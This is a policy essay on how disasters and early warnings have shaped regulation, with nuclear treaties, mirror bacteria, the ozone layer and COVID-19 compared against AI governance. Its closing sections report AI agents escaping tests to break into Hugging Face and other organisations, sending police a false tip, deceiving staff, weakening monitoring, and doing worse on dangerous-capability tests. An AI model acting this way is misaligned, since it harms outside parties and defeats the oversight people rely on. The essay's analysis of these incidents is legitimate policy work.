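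After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, governments briefly considered measures that would have seemed absurd a few years earlier. Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the UN in June 1946, an international authority would have controlled uranium and run all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. According to a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz discusses, Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way of preserving American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work she also covers, identify other obstacles, including fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American political manoeuvring. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

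The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, when five countries had nuclear weapons. Those five kept their weapons and promised to negotiate on disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any and accepted inspections, and in return they could get help with civil nuclear power. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them now, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

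The treaty came 23 years after two bombs had killed well over 100,000 people, so it was late if the harm is the use of nuclear weapons in war. It was early if the harm is a war between nuclear powers, or the spread of the weapons to dozens of countries. David Krueger is right that people understood the power of nuclear weapons in advance. But every attempt at control that relied on this understanding alone failed, and the binding rule came only after everyone had seen what the bomb could do.

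### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) considered a bacterium with all of these molecules reversed. Immune systems identify invaders largely by shape, so they might fail to recognise it, and so might the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. The 38 researchers, some of whom had long hoped to make such an organism, could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

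They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence shows that the danger is not real. They also rejected the solution that scientists had adopted at Asilomar, which was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, because once a weakened mirror bacterium existed, others could fairly easily remove its weaknesses or build a stronger one by the same method.

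Waiting for evidence is difficult here because nobody can confirm some of the worst predictions without making the organism, as The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that there would be few reliable early warning signs, and that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeded. The argument for banning superintelligence in advance is similar.

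Unlike superintelligence, mirror bacteria would bring few benefits that people can't get another way. Mirror-image molecules may make good drugs because the body is slow to break them down, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. Adamala and colleagues would therefore allow research on these molecules but prohibit making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. Scientists still disagree about how early to stop research that could lead to a mirror bacterium, according to The Straits Times, because the same techniques also produce useful medicines.

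Official bodies have responded quickly to the danger of mirror life, considering that it was at least a decade away in 2024. A German biosafety committee examined the analysis and supported its main findings, according to Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025). In March 2026, scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General published a brief describing the risks as "extraordinarily high". According to United Nations University's summary, the brief calls for responsible policy well before mirror life becomes feasible. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a global moratorium.

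The United States adopted a binding ban on federal funding for creating mirror organisms on 20 July 2026, 19 months after the warning in *Science*. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) contains the ban and carries out Trump's 2025 order on gain-of-function research. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposed work falls under the policy, and reviewers may audit up to a quarter of the statements that it does not. Anyone who fails to recognise and report forbidden work can lose federal funding for up to five years. Agencies had 180 days to write detailed guidance, so the system was not yet fully in place in December.

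Like the 1976 guidelines, this rule is a condition of funding. A laboratory that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow it, and according to a footnote, stopping all such research would take further legislation. There is no global ban, and RAND expects that some scientists may go ahead because they reject the warnings or think they can control the risk.

### Autonomous weapons

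An autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets with little or no human control. Governments have discussed such weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which also produced the ban on blinding lasers. Russia, the United States and others opposed negotiating a treaty, and a review conference in December 2021 failed to start negotiations (News, *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots*, 2021).

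The next review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a somewhat stronger result. Members agreed to develop an international instrument within two years, but left open whether it would be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Cyprus Mail, *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, 2026). An expert group will draft the text and recommend its legal form (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

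The great powers accepted a ban on blinding lasers under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1995, but its members have not agreed on a treaty on autonomous weapons. This is probably because armies had little need for blinding lasers and see autonomous weapons as central to future wars. The CCW's consensus rule lets any one of its 128 members block a treaty, but the same rule applied in 1995. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as campaigners did for landmines and cluster munitions, though diplomats warned in 2021 that this would achieve little if the countries that make autonomous weapons stayed out.

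A treaty in 2028 may also no longer count as early. Activists say that drones able to choose and strike targets on their own have already been used in some conflicts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

### Whether only cheap bans come early

Someone who doubts that governments will restrict AI in advance could argue that, in nearly all of these cases, governments gave up only what they hardly wanted. That description fits blinding lasers, military bases in Antarctica, bombs in orbit, human clones and mirror bacteria. The long deadlock over autonomous weapons also supports the argument, since the countries that object are those that would give up the most.

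Recombinant DNA fits this pattern less well. The experiments excited biologists and later became the basis of a large industry. But scientists postponed the riskiest ones only briefly and soon resumed most of the others under precautions, so they never had to give up the technology. This suggests that people may accept a pause on something valuable if they can see how the pause will end.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is harder to reconcile with the objection. The United States and the Soviet Union had both spent heavily on defences against nuclear missiles. Each feared that it would have to build more missiles if the other built a nationwide defence. They agreed to limit themselves to two small sites each before either side had a nationwide system. The large radars that missile defence requires were visible to spy satellites. In 1983 the United States used satellites to find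 a Soviet radar that broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union later admitted the violation and dismantled the radar. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States openly withdrew in 2002.

| Restriction | What members gave up | Outside checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Very little | Inspections at any time | Has held |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Very little | None | Has held |
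| Biological weapons, 1972 | Little for the United States, more for the Soviet Union | None | The Soviet Union broke it |
| Missile defence, 1972 | A major weapon | Satellites | Held for 30 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The most powerful weapon, for all but five members | Inspections | Mostly held |

The table suggests that a cheap ban can survive without checks, while an expensive one needs them. A simple calculation shows why. Let *g* be what a member would gain by cheating unnoticed, *L* what it would lose if the others caught it, and *d* the chance that they catch it in time. Cheating pays on average if (1 − *d*)*g* is more than *dL*, so to deter it the others need

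*d* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *L*).

If the gain from a violation (*g*) is a tenth of the loss from being caught, a 9 percent chance of detection (*d*) is enough to deter it. The chance needed rises to 50 percent if the gain equals the loss, and to 90 percent if the gain is nine times the loss. For blinding lasers, *g* was close to zero. Soviet leaders evidently thought *g* was large for biological weapons, and without inspections *d* was small.

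The objection is therefore too strong as a general rule, but the bans that required large sacrifices had advantages that a ban on advanced AI may lack. Both superpowers wanted the limits on missile defence, and they could push weaker countries to accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty while keeping their own weapons. American controls on chip exports are also expensive for American companies, but they are meant to hold back a rival. A ban on superintelligence would have to restrain the leading countries themselves, and the American president currently wants to encourage the technology.

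Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, but superintelligence itself earns nothing yet, so a ban on it alone would cost as little today as a ban on mirror bacteria. Adding a safety margin would cost more. Chemists can sell mirror-image molecules without making a mirror organism, but AI companies use the same large training runs to improve their products and to approach the systems that a ban is meant to prevent. A pause at 10^25 operations would therefore deprive them of product improvements they want now. That cost will probably rise as more businesses come to depend on each new generation of models, which is a reason to act sooner if a ban is worth having at all.

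Private investors also pay for most frontier AI, so a government can't control it by attaching conditions to grants, as NIH did. Chip controls are the nearest substitute. A large data centre is easier to find than a biological weapons laboratory, so in this respect AI looks more like missile defence, at least as long as frontier training needs thousands of chips.

*g* would depend partly on what a country's leaders believed. It would be negative if they were sure that a superintelligence would kill everyone. If they expected to control it, *g* might be enormous, and *L* might be small because nobody could punish them afterwards. Then even a high chance of detection might not deter them, and other countries would have to stop the training run before it finished. With 200,000 chips instead of 20,000, a run of 10^26 operations would take about six days instead of two months, so inspectors who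 came once a month could miss it.

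## What decides whether a disaster leads to a good rule

The severity of a disaster does not determine what kind of rule follows it. Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 are the only nuclear accidents rated level 7, the top of the international severity scale. Governments adopted two treaties within five months of Chernobyl, but only a voluntary plan after Fukushima.

### Kingdon's account of policy change

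The best-known explanation comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on 247 interviews about health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon described three largely separate processes. People come to see a condition as a problem, often because of a disaster or a striking statistic. Specialists develop proposals and argue about them for years, usually with little public attention. Political conditions change with elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. When all three are favourable at once, a policy window opens, and someone then has to attach a proposal to the problem.

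After a disaster, there is only a short time to pass a good rule. Officials may pass a weak measure and feel they have dealt with the problem, or the event may drop out of the news. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gabsherm infers that the groups with the most influence on a law after a crisis are those that refined their proposals beforehand.

A proposal may be older than the problem and fit it badly. Senator Kefauver wrote his drug bill mainly to lower prices, but it passed because of thalidomide. Kingdon's account is also hard to refute, since anyone can explain a failed proposal afterwards by saying the politics were unfavourable. The account is more useful as a list of what to prepare than as a way to predict when a law will pass.

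### Three nuclear accidents

About 140,000 people left their homes after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, although it released little radiation. A presidential commission criticised reactor operator training and emergency planning, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules on both. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects every American nuclear plant and compares their performance. Plant owners had good reason to cooperate, because another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

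Other countries studied the accident and improved their training, but no treaty followed. Hardly any harm had crossed a border, and American officials could correct the failures with domestic rules.

Chernobyl exposed a gap that no country could close alone, because no general treaty required countries to warn their neighbours of a nuclear accident. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish plant detected radiation two days later. On 26 September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted one convention on early notification of nuclear accidents and another on emergency assistance.

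The IAEA made this speed possible. The Soviet Union was already a member, and the agency's staff understood both reactors and treaties. Negotiators could work from voluntary guidelines the agency had published on the same two subjects in 1984 and 1985. In 1989 nuclear operators around the world founded an association modelled on the American institute. Although Three Mile Island had not led to a treaty, it had led to an inspection system that others could copy.

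The two conventions mostly cover what governments do after an accident, and neither sets rules for designing or running a reactor. Governments did not adopt a treaty on reactor safety until 1994, and it relies on members reviewing one another's reports and carries no penalties. If an AI disaster followed the same course, governments might agree within months to warn one another about AI accidents but take eight years to agree on how to prevent them.

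After Fukushima, IAEA members endorsed a voluntary action plan in September 2011. Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment to the 1994 treaty, but the United States and others opposed it, and in 2015 members settled for a non-binding declaration. The international response may have been limited partly because the treaties missing in 1986 already existed by 2011. National responses were much stronger, as they had been after Three Mile Island. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, and Germany decided to close all its reactors.

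### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a hypothesis about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

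The chlorine atom emerges unchanged, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, so Molina and Rowland's work implied that people would get more skin cancer, though nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

Many Americans stopped buying spray cans that contained CFCs, and in March 1978 the US government banned nearly all such cans. Companies already had cheap substitutes for CFCs in spray cans but none ready for refrigeration, and for about ten years the industry successfully resisted wider limits. During that time, the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of how much of the ozone layer CFCs would eventually destroy, from about 16 percent in 1979 to 2 to 4 percent by 1984.

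Governments kept negotiating through the UN Environment Programme and adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985. It committed members to research and set out how they could add binding limits later, but it did not require anyone to reduce CFCs. Eight weeks afterwards, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third, a loss now known as the ozone hole.

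Scientists disagreed about what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and some blamed changing winds. Governments still adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, which committed industrial countries to halving their use of CFCs by 1999. About two weeks later, researchers who had flown through the hole announced strong evidence that chlorine was responsible.

| Date | Step | Time since the hypothesis | Ozone loss known at the time |
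|---|---|---|---|
| March 1978 | US ban on most CFC spray cans | 3 years 9 months | None |
| March 1985 | Vienna Convention | 10 years 9 months | None published |
| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol | 13 years 3 months | Over Antarctica, cause disputed |
| June 1990 | Agreement to end CFC use by 2000 | 16 years | Over Antarctica and the north, cause established |

The industry's interests had changed by 1987. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986, when it judged that it could develop and sell substitutes. American companies also wanted European competitors to face the same limits. The Reagan administration usually opposed regulation, but Secretary of State George Shultz supported a strong treaty. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and in 1990 members added a fund to help poorer countries comply.

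The American spray-can ban was clearly an early rule. The Montreal Protocol came after the first visible damage to the ozone layer, but before anyone had shown that the loss harmed people on a large scale. The discovery of the ozone hole probably made the protocol stronger and brought it forward. Negotiators could agree on the protocol within 28 months of the discovery because they had already spent years on the treaty they attached it to.

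### COVID-19

SARS killed fewer than 800 people in 2003. Two years later, members of the World Health Organization adopted a binding revision of the International Health Regulations, the main international rules on outbreaks. They had decided in 1995 to revise them, and much of the work was under way when SARS appeared.

COVID-19 killed at least 20 million people and cost the world economy more than $10 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system*. WHO's members decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it does not bind any country yet because countries cannot ratify it until they agree on an annex.

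The annex would cover the sharing of germs and the vaccines developed from them. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) reports that wealthy countries have accepted that 20 percent of the vaccines made in a pandemic emergency should go to WHO. Poorer countries want companies to sign contracts before they can use the genetic data, because a company could otherwise refuse later. Wealthy countries object that this would slow research when speed matters most. The United States, which has left WHO, is making separate deals with individual countries.

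In November 2026 member states again promised to finish the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). If they do, they will have finished more than seven years after WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency, and countries will still have to ratify the agreement.

National rules on risky pathogen research were also slow. The American policy of July 2026 bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work, as well as for creating mirror organisms. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, calls it the first explicit prohibition of such research. The law firm Jones Day (2026) reports that officials are still considering how to regulate privately funded work. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) invited comments until 19 October on a draft policy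 that would replace the 1976 recombinant DNA guidelines and cover all biological hazards.

### Five conditions for an international agreement

A comparison of these cases suggests five conditions that make a disaster more likely to lead to an international agreement:

- **Existing institutions:** a trusted body can bring governments together and draft a text.
- **Clear cause:** investigators can show what happened and who was responsible.
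- **Harm across borders:** several countries suffer directly.
- **Aligned interests:** the important governments and companies gain from cooperating.
- **Available solutions:** somebody has already worked out a remedy.

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Ozone hole | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institutions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but weak |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Not until after the protocol | No |
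| Harm across borders | No | Yes | Expected | Yes |
| Aligned interests | Little need to cooperate | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Available solutions | National ones | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| International result | No treaty | Two conventions in 5 months | Binding cuts in 28 months | Agreement not in force |

Four cases are too few to establish five conditions. A condition that has no influence, and is equally likely to be present or absent in each case, would still match all four outcomes one time in 16. A researcher who considered ten such conditions would have about a 48 percent chance of finding at least one that matched all four. Researchers also tend to pick famous cases, and they judge the conditions after they know the results, which makes it easy to decide that interests were aligned once governments have signed an agreement.

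The ozone hole suggests that a proven cause may not be necessary, although negotiators did have a well-developed hypothesis. The Titanic, which is not among the four cases, suggests that an existing institution may not be necessary either. The ship sank in April 1912, and 21 months later governments signed a convention on lifeboats, radio watches and ice patrols, even though there was no permanent international agency for safety at sea. Governments can build a forum from nothing, though it probably takes longer than using the IAEA did.

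*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, compares the 2008 financial crisis, COVID-19 and WannaCry. WannaCry, a malicious program, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in 2017, and led to reforms in Britain but very little international regulation. The paper also stresses existing institutions and a clear cause, but adds that a good rule is more likely when the harm falls about equally on all the major powers, so that none of them sees an advantage in it. This second comparison makes the list somewhat more credible, though the two comparisons share a case and each covers very few.

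An AI disaster in late 2026 would probably meet only some of the conditions. No international body is responsible for coordinating a response, as *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* points out. AI safety institutes in several countries work together on tests, but they could not convene a treaty conference with the authority the IAEA had in 1986.

The cause of an AI disaster might be hard to establish. If an AI system shut down several stock exchanges, investigators would have to find out whether the model malfunctioned, its owner set it up badly or an attacker misused it. The company under suspicion would hold most of the records. Software crosses borders easily, so the harm could too, but a government whose rival suffered most might see little reason to cooperate.

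Aligned interests are the most doubtful condition. DuPont could replace CFCs with another product, but frontier AI companies have no obvious substitute for theirs, and the United States and China each fear falling behind. Work on solutions is further along. Researchers have drafted a treaty, members of Congress have introduced bills, and engineers have demonstrated location checks for chips, though nobody has tested a full system for verifying limits on training.

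An AI disaster therefore seems more likely to lead to national laws than to a strong treaty. Congress regulated steamboats and medicines without needing harm across borders or agreement with a rival. An agreement to report AI accidents would also be fairly easy to reach, because members would give up little and everyone would want the warnings.

### Laws drafted in advance

Advocates can shorten the decision lag by having a draft ready, as campaigners did with the drug bill that had been before Congress since 1933. Hydrofluorocarbons replaced CFCs in many products but turned out to warm the climate. According to Chatham House, a complete American-led proposal to reduce them existed years before governments agreed on the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

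Chatham House recommends settling the purpose and main duties of a draft agreement before a crisis, with separate parts that governments can choose from to suit the crisis. The agreement should also rely on existing enforcement bodies. A draft can't create political will, but governments can agree on much of the wording while nobody is under pressure to sign.

Campaigners can also plan their own response. *You (Yes You) Need a February 2020 Checklist for AI Policy* reports that some people found such plans very helpful after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though this is only what they told the memo's author. Company executives who want to shape the laws that follow a first AI catastrophe will presumably have draft laws ready too, and a legislature in a hurry may choose whichever draft is easiest to pass.

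### Rules triggered by a measured capability

A law can also take effect when a measurement crosses a threshold, before any harm occurs. Bank regulators adopted such a rule after the 2008 crisis. Each year they score the largest banks on their size, their links to other banks and similar measures. A bank scores 130 points if its share of the sample's total, averaged across these measures, is about 1.3 percent. At that level it must hold extra capital equal to 1 percent of its risk-weighted assets, even if it is not in trouble, and the requirement rises with the score.

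For AI, the trigger could be a test result. For example, if a model could break into well-defended networks without help, the law might forbid its release until the developer had secured the model. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that some AI companies already have voluntary policies that tie planned safety measures to the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. It finds that such policies fit well with the prevention and warning stages of China's emergency-response system, so American and Chinese officials might be able to use similar triggers.

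A capability trigger measures the danger more directly than a compute threshold does, so better training methods would not make it obsolete in the same way. People who doubt that a capability will ever appear may also accept a rule that takes effect only if it does. But a developer can run the full test only once the model exists, and the result may be wrong. Researchers have found models that do worse when they are being tested for dangerous abilities.

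False alarms are a problem too. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test flags 95 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the rest. It flags 19 dangerous models and 98 harmless ones, so only about 16 percent of its alarms are real. A sensible law would therefore require closer tests and better security after a first alarm, and allow a ban only after independent testers had confirmed the result.

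### Incident reports and inspectors

In the autumn of 1974 an airliner descending towards Dulles airport, near Washington, nearly hit a mountain because its crew had misunderstood their clearance to land. The airline warned its own pilots. Six weeks later another airline's crew made the same mistake, and all 92 people on board died. In 1976 the US government set up a confidential system through which any pilot could report a near miss, with some protection from penalties.

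Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), propose something similar for AI. They would at first require reports only of severe, narrowly defined events and keep reporting of smaller ones voluntary, because they fear that a broad duty would overwhelm officials with poor reports. Congress had passed no such law when they wrote. Compulsory reporting could shorten the recognition lag considerably, because investigators would not depend on companies to report their failures voluntarily.

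Somebody also has to read and check the reports. If a standing inspectorate already had trained staff and a legal right to enter sites when a disaster happened, it could begin enforcing a new rule at once. Frances Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the American market because reviewing drug applications was already her job. Chatham House suggests giving the AI safety institutes a formal role in a crisis. The institutes would need far more money for this. The American one had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon alone had put $4 billion into Anthropic, according to Gailmard and colleagues.

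Better detection helps only if officials are willing to act. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) separates failures to notice a danger from failures to respond to a known one. An inspectorate mainly prevents the first kind, and it cannot add functions to chips that people already own.

### The danger of haste

After the Titanic sank with too few lifeboats, lawmakers required ships to carry more. In July 1915 the steamship Eastland rolled over beside a dock in Chicago, and 844 people died. Its owners had added lifeboats and rafts to the upper decks about three weeks earlier. This response to the Titanic probably contributed to the Eastland disaster, although the extra weight was not the only cause, since the ship had tipped dangerously before.

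A law can also go far beyond the event that prompted it. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and the government later used one section to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. In 2014 an official oversight board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. An expiry date offers limited protection because legislators can renew the law. The section was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept renewing it until 2020.

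Critics see a similar problem in the new American rules on pathogen research. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the government suspended 40 projects in 2025 as possible gain-of-function work, and about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict. *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective criteria. The White House took more than a year to write the policy, so even a rule written slowly can be poorly targeted.

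After an AI attack on a power grid, Congress might ban AI hacking tools but not restrict large training runs, repeating the mistake of preparing only for the last accident. Or it might ban the publication of all AI models, including thousands that could never attack a grid. Separate draft rules for computer attacks, biological weapons and loss of control would make both mistakes less likely.

Governments can also issue a temporary order first and write a permanent rule later. In March 2019 the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash. It let the aircraft fly again 20 months later, once Boeing had changed the software and the regulator had approved new pilot training. Congress passed a broader law on aircraft certification the following month, after investigators had explained both crashes. The regulator could act within days because it already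 had the power to ground an aircraft. No American agency has a comparable general power over frontier AI.

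## What governments have done after AI harms and near misses

In the short legal record on AI so far, officials have sometimes responded to a harm within weeks if an existing law covered it. Legislators who had to write a new law took seven to twenty months in the cases below. Hardly any of the resulting rules limit the development of frontier AI. The months since July 2026 are the closest thing to a test of whether harms or near misses lead to such limits.

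### Laws after limited harms

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of residents got a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to save their votes for November. The state's attorney general made the complaints public the next day in the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (2024). On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" voices under a 1991 law, effective immediately (FCC, 2024).

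The FCC could act in 18 days because it only had to interpret a word in an existing law. It had also opened an inquiry into AI phone calls the previous November, according to Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The ruling did less than many headlines claimed. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) notes that callers may still use AI voices if they follow the restrictions on recorded messages, which often means getting consent first. Convicting someone was harder than clarifying the law. New Hampshire charged the political consultant Steven Kramer with voter suppression in May 2024, but a jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in 2025. The FCC fined him $6 million.

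Governments took longer to act on companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had died by suicide after weeks of talking to one. In February 2024 a 14-year-old in Florida, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot made by Character.AI, and his mother sued the company that October. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and to remind users known to be minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine. New York had put a shorter set of similar rules in its state budget that May.

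California's first law was fairly mild, but the state passed a stricter one, SB 1119, eleven months later. Steamboat passengers waited more than 14 years for a comparable correction. SB 1119 requires operators to determine users' ages or apply child protections to everyone, and to undergo independent safety audits, according to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026). Intentional violations can carry penalties of up to $15,000 for each affected child.

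Journalists were writing about AI-made pornography of celebrities by December 2017. In October 2023, a classmate used AI to make fake nude pictures of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and several of her friends. Berry and her mother campaigned for what became the Take It Down Act, which the House passed by 409 votes to 2 and President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The act immediately made it a federal crime to publish such images without consent, and gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a request.

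Around the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within about two weeks, using existing powers over online services. The European Union was already discussing amendments to its AI Act, and legislators added a ban on AI systems that make such images. The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, and the ban applied from 2 December.

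| Harm | Binding response | Days until it became law | Days until people had to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Biden call, January 2024 | FCC ruling | 18 | 18 |
| Death of Sewell Setzer, February 2024 | California's SB 243 | 593 | 673 |
| Fake nudes of Texas pupils, October 2023 | Take It Down Act | About 595 | About 960 for platforms |
| Grok images, December 2025 | EU ban | About 215 | About 340 |

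The European figure is low for a new law because legislators could add the ban to a bill they were already considering. The lags are much longer when counted from the first warning, as they were for steamboats. For deepfakes, the time to a federal law rises from 19 months to almost seven and a half years.

These laws also required little of the companies that build frontier AI. Few businesses depend on fake nudes of schoolgirls, and a company can add a procedure for responding to suicidal users to a chatbot without making the underlying model any weaker. The record is therefore good evidence that legislators will act on AI when the victims are identifiable and the remedy places little burden on companies. It is much weaker evidence about whether they will stop a company from training a more powerful system.

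### Rules adopted before a catastrophe

Several governments have also adopted binding rules to guard against AI catastrophes that have not yet happened. The strongest are the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which began to apply on 2 August 2025. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. If a model took more than 10^25 operations to train, the law presumes that it poses a systemic risk. Its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

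The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later, three weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The recall power makes the AI Act closer to a ban than the American state laws are. But it applies to models on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a company keeps for its own use in California. The Sanders-Casar bill would pause development at 10^25 operations, the same threshold at which the AI Act requires more tests and reports.

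California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained on more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the main duties, which are to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and follow them. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold.

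SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so an AI system could break into another company's computers without necessarily triggering a report. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature first passed a version that barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban before signing. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than both by requiring safety audits, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*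 (2026).

All these rules came before any AI catastrophe, which shows that binding rules can pass without one. But most are process rules, and politicians removed the provisions that came closest to restricting development. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a year before he signed the weaker SB 53, and New York dropped its prohibition. These rules are therefore consistent with the view that real limits will come only after a disaster.

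A rule adopted early may also take effect late. The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, should have started on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the package with the Grok ban postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. Industry had pressed for a delay, but another reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. The first harmonised standard under the Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal only on 14 October 2026, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The high-risk duties will now take effect more than three years after they were adopted.

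### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, and in September it reported a fourth case. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google also disclosed unauthorised activity by its models that month, and that OpenAI's agents had probed American and Australian government websites.

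The disclosures continued in the autumn. Anthropic said its agents had tried to apply for visas on a State Department website and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. OpenAI reported that agents doing internal coding work had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring systems (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). There are no reports of deaths from any of these incidents.

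Some of the American response predated the break-in. On 2 June Trump signed an order that set up voluntary government checks of frontier models before release. He had cancelled a signing ceremony in May because he feared the order would get in the way of America's lead over China, Fortune (2026) reports. An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. The signed order allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), while some industry officials had wanted 14. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in June. It would require incident reports, independent audits and ongoing safety assessments, and it became the leading bipartisan bill on frontier AI.

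### From company pauses to a White House accord

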